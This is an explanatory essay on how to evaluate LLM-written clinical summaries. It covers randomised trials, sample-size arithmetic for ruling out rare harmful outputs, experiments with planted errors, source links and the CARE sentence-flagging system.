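Researchers can reuse the design of the BT-45 experiment with few changes, rotating the formats among readers and scoring the actions the readers choose. But Reiter warned in teaching slides from before the LLM era that such a test evaluates one specific system, and that small changes to BT-45 or STOP would probably have changed the results. An LLM's output can change even between runs of the same system, so researchers should save the texts they test and use several outputs for each scenario. They should also include some outputs with known errors, which the BT-45 experiment did not do.

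Reiter describes a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues that suggests caution about using simulated readers to save money. LLMs handled health queries well when they received a full description of the case or when another LLM played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often explained their problems confusingly. The study looked at conversations, not summaries, but a tool like Scout also depends on what its users type.

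Before nurses on the Edinburgh ward used BT-Nurse's summaries, the team checked them for anything that could harm care, and removed nothing. An LLM trial can start the same way, but nobody could check all of Scout's 80,465 tasks. Hospitals have to check samples instead, and check again when the model or prompt changes.

Routine use also allows a cheaper comparison. *We should evaluate real-world impact!* (Reiter, 2023) describes work by Reiter's student Francesco Moramarco on a program that drafted consultation summaries for doctors to edit. Moramarco compared about 5,000 real consultations that used the program with others that did not. The program saved some time, though perhaps less than its developers had hoped, and the edited drafts contained fewer errors than summaries written by hand. Because use of the program was not randomly assigned, part of the difference could come from which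 doctors or consultations used it.

### Randomised trials and changing models

The Kyoto trial randomly assigned physicians to edit LLM drafts or write from scratch. Seventeen completed it, and each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six fictional eye patients.

| Average result | Written from scratch | Edited LLM draft | Unedited LLM draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of discharge summary (0 to 10) | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
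| Quality of referral letter (0 to 10) | 6.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

In the main analysis, editing a draft instead of writing from scratch saved 59 seconds per discharge summary and added 53 seconds per referral letter, but neither difference was statistically significant. Quality improved for both types of document, though significantly only for referral letters. The unedited drafts scored worst, so an evaluation of the LLM's text alone would have missed the benefit of combining LLM drafting with human editing.

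The trial ran in February and March 2025 with Gemini-2.0-flash-lite, a small model that the team chose for speed. Much stronger models were available by the time the paper appeared in October 2026, so the trial's time and quality figures are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

A trial that measures patient outcomes needs many more people. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in Kenya in which 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from an LLM. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other group, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The tool gave advice on care and did not write summaries, but its trial, like STOP's, shows how many patients are needed to study rare outcomes. It also shows that a large trial can be quick, since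 the researchers enrolled all the patients in under three months.

To keep a trial relevant, researchers could assign clinicians to a summary service, including its checks, let the supplier update the model during the trial, and log each version. The result would describe the service over that period, but the average could hide an update that made the summaries worse. Each new version would therefore still need a test on saved records before it went live.

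### Reiter's case for testing impact and worst cases

Reiter's history of NLG evaluation describes a shift from mixed methods in 2000 to standard scores and shared competitions by 2010. By 2020, evaluation had become a research subject of its own, and by 2026 LLM graders and expert annotation were common. He expects researchers to pay much more attention to real-world impact, qualitative evidence and safety by 2036, although most evaluations will probably still use simpler and cheaper methods.

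He argues that average scores can hide safety problems. A medical LLM that gives good output in 99.9% of cases and harmful output in 0.1% is not acceptable, he writes, yet it would get an excellent average score on almost any metric. A representative sample can measure average performance, but finding the worst cases requires deliberately searching unusual and hostile inputs and monitoring the system in use.

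Current practice falls far short of this. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of LLM clinical summaries, found through a PubMed search covering June 2024 to September 2025.

| Type of evaluation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Failures, such as inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations | 16 |
| Utility, such as efficiency and readability | 8 |
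| Bias, such as differences by race or gender | 7 |
| Risk to patient safety | 1 |

The one study of patient safety used risk matrices, tables that combine the likelihood of an error with the severity of its harm. Counting failures is only a first step toward this kind of analysis.

Impact studies are even rarer in computer science. Reiter (2025), in *More on evaluating impact*, puts them at 0.1% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. Companies told him that they do measure impact but keep the results confidential. They also have little reason to publish unfavourable results.

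The usual objection to trials is their cost. A reader of Reiter's 2023 article replied that a new drug takes years to develop, so a trial is a reasonable part of the expense. But a developer can change an LLM's behaviour by rewriting a prompt, and the reader argued that testing each change in a trial would cost vastly more than making it. The reader accepted that safety-critical fields such as medicine should require trials, but doubted that they were practical given how fast computer science moves.

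Reiter argued that most sciences accept that expensive experiments are necessary, and that a few of them would make the cheaper methods more trustworthy. Medical researchers can compare a quick measurement with patients' eventual outcomes and adjust it, but language researchers have almost no outcomes to compare with. None of the automatic scores Moramarco tested was a good predictor of how long doctors took to correct a summary. The best was simple edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, which did better than BERTScore.

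A 2025 software trial by Becker and colleagues, which Reiter cites, supports his point that easily collected measures can mislead. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks, about half with LLM tools. The tools made them 19% slower, although LLMs did very well on coding benchmarks and the developers thought the tools had helped. The 19% figure comes from early-2025 tools used on code the developers already knew, so it is poor evidence about current ones. But Stanford's physicians also overestimated the time they had saved, so users' impressions are weak evidence in both software and medicine.

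The objection holds for individual prompt changes, but it doesn't justify running no trials. A hospital could run one trial of the service to find out which cheap measures correlate with the outcome, then apply those measures to each update. It would need to recheck the measures from time to time, because a score that reflects one model's faults may not reflect the next model's.

### How many summaries it takes to rule out a rare harm

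Suppose experts check n summaries and find none harmful. If the true rate of harmful summaries is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Summaries checked, none harmful | Upper bound on the harmful rate |
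|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The vetting of BT-Nurse found no harmful summaries, but by this rule that result would exclude only harm rates above about 1.8%, even if all 165 trials had used different summaries. At a rate of 0.1%, Scout would produce about 80 harmful outputs in 11 months.

Checking 3,000 summaries at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. A good system could still fail the test. If its true rate of harmful summaries were 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, reviewers would have a 45% chance of finding at least one among the 3,000. Finding one would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%, and the team would then have to check about 4,700 summaries in total, without finding a second, to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

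The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful summary. If they notice only 60%, finding none in 3,000 summaries gives an upper bound of 0.17% on the rate of harmful summaries. The summaries must be a random sample of those the tool will write, and ten summaries of one patient's record provide less information than summaries of ten patients. Strictly, the count starts again with every new model or prompt, whereas test results for an unaltered rule-based program remain valid as long as its input stays similar.

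Evaluators can find faults faster by deliberately choosing difficult records, such as those of patients whose last potassium value was abnormal. These records cannot give an overall fault rate, so evaluators still need the random sample.

Even finding no harmful summaries among 3,000 would only exclude harmful-summary rates above 0.1%, a rate Reiter calls unacceptable. Excluding rates above 0.01% would take 30,000 summaries with none harmful. His standard may be too strict for summaries, because doctors write harmful ones too. A hospital could reasonably ask whether the LLM's rate is lower than its doctors' rate, but it would then have to measure both.

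### An experiment with tables, lists and prose

The second design tests whether readers miss more errors in fluent prose. Researchers would present the same facts as a table, a plain list and a paragraph, each with or without a planted error. For the invented patient, a line in the correct list might be "Potassium, day 4: 3.2 mmol/L", and the version with the error would give 4.4 instead. Readers would have the record at hand, flag anything that looked wrong, and choose what to do next.

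The list makes it possible to separate the effect of layout (table versus list) from the effect of connected sentences (list versus paragraph). The paragraph must not add causes or judgements, because all three versions must contain the same facts. The correct versions show how often readers raise false alarms, which the signal detection measures require.

Suppose readers detect 60% of the errors in tables, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 45% in prose. The number of independent judgements needed for each format is:

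n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Only judgements of texts with a planted error count towards the 170, so three formats need 510 of these, plus judgements of the correct versions. Detecting a fall to only 55% would take about 1,530 per format.

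Those figures cover one comparison. Reiter advises in his slides dividing the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, so testing all three pairs of formats would raise the 170 to about 227. The researchers could instead choose table versus prose as the main comparison before they start.

Using each reader for several texts saves on recruitment but makes the judgements less informative, because a careful reader tends to be careful every time. If each reader sees only one format, the required number grows by this factor:

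1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the number of texts with errors that each reader judges, and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same reader. With five texts and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. Each format then needs 306 judgements, from about 62 readers.

In the Kyoto trial, ignoring this would have made a non-significant result appear significant. Takayama and colleagues found a saving of 59 seconds per discharge summary, with a P value of 0.18 when they accounted for several documents coming from each physician. When they treated every document as independent, the P value was 0.047.

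Readers could also see all three formats in rotation, as in the BT-45 experiment. Differences between careful and careless readers would then largely cancel out, and the study would need fewer people. But someone who catches an error in the first text may read the next one more suspiciously. Readers will also be more alert than they would be on a ward if half the texts contain errors, but if only one in ten does, each reader has to judge 50 texts to see five with errors.

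### Links from statements to their sources

Some safeguards work while the clinician is reading, such as the links to source notes that NYU added to its LLM drafts after its study. William Small, the study's lead author, told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*) that users need to know both that AI makes errors and that it can convince clinicians its output is correct.

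Such links should help most with invented facts, because no note supports them. They help less with the other faults, because an omitted fact has no sentence to link from, and a link to a mistaken note leads the reader to the same mistake. For the invented patient, "potassium settled" could link to a note from day 3 that reads "potassium back to normal". A reader who checked it would become more confident in a claim that was false by day 4.

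NYU has not published a measurement of the links' effect. It plans a randomised trial that will give only some clinicians the whole tool, then compare the quality of their notes and the time they take. That design cannot separate the effect of the links from the effect of the drafts. Giving clinicians the same drafts with and without links, and planting errors in some of the drafts, would isolate the effect of the links.

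### CARE and its statistical guarantees

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, developed a system that marks sentences for a clinician to check. It puts red flags on summary sentences that may lack support and blue flags on source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. They set its thresholds using conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to keep a chosen type of error below a chosen rate on average.

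Setting it up takes three steps. GPT-5 first labels a set of example documents, deciding which summary sentences have support and which important source sentences the summary leaves out. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then scores each sentence five times, and the system averages the scores. Finally, the system looks for thresholds that flag as little as possible while meeting the target. For unsupported sentences, the condition is:

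n ÷ (n + 1) × R + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ 0.15

R is the share of the n example documents with at least one unflagged unsupported sentence. With 350 examples, at most 51 may have one. For omissions, the target is to leave no more than 15% of a document's missing facts unflagged on average, and the method gives 95% confidence in that limit. This needs at least 19 examples, by the same reasoning as the 3 ÷ n rule, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05.

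The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A limit of 15% is 150 times the 0.1% that Reiter rejects, although the two figures measure different things, since many unsupported sentences are harmless. The limit applies to the average over all documents, so it may not hold for a particular group of patients. The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels and on new documents resembling the examples. Hospitals can choose a stricter limit, but this produces more flags.

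In tests, the average error stayed below the limit for all five document types. The amount left to check varied widely, as these four show.

| Source | Summary sentences flagged | Source sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 24.4% | 26.4% |
| Consultation transcripts | 13.7% | 29.3% |
| Hospital stays in MIMIC | 13.5% | 62.0% |
| Notes for discharge summaries from a private collection | 22.6% | 65.7% |

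Red flags look practical. On 46 documents that clinicians had labelled, the system flagged 73 of the 83 sentences they considered unsupported (88%). Blue flags are much less useful for long records. In the private collection, they covered an average of 236 source sentences per document, so a clinician who followed them all would read about two thirds of the record.

Bedi and colleagues also had three clinicians complete 75 reviews, about half with the flags. With flags, the share of omissions marked by either the clinician or CARE rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. But this share includes omissions that CARE flagged and the clinician ignored. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians edited unsupported sentences about as often without a red flag as with one. CARE can therefore point to many of the right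 sentences, but there is no good evidence yet that it leads clinicians to correct more errors. The experiment with planted errors could test this by adding a fourth format, the same paragraph with flags.
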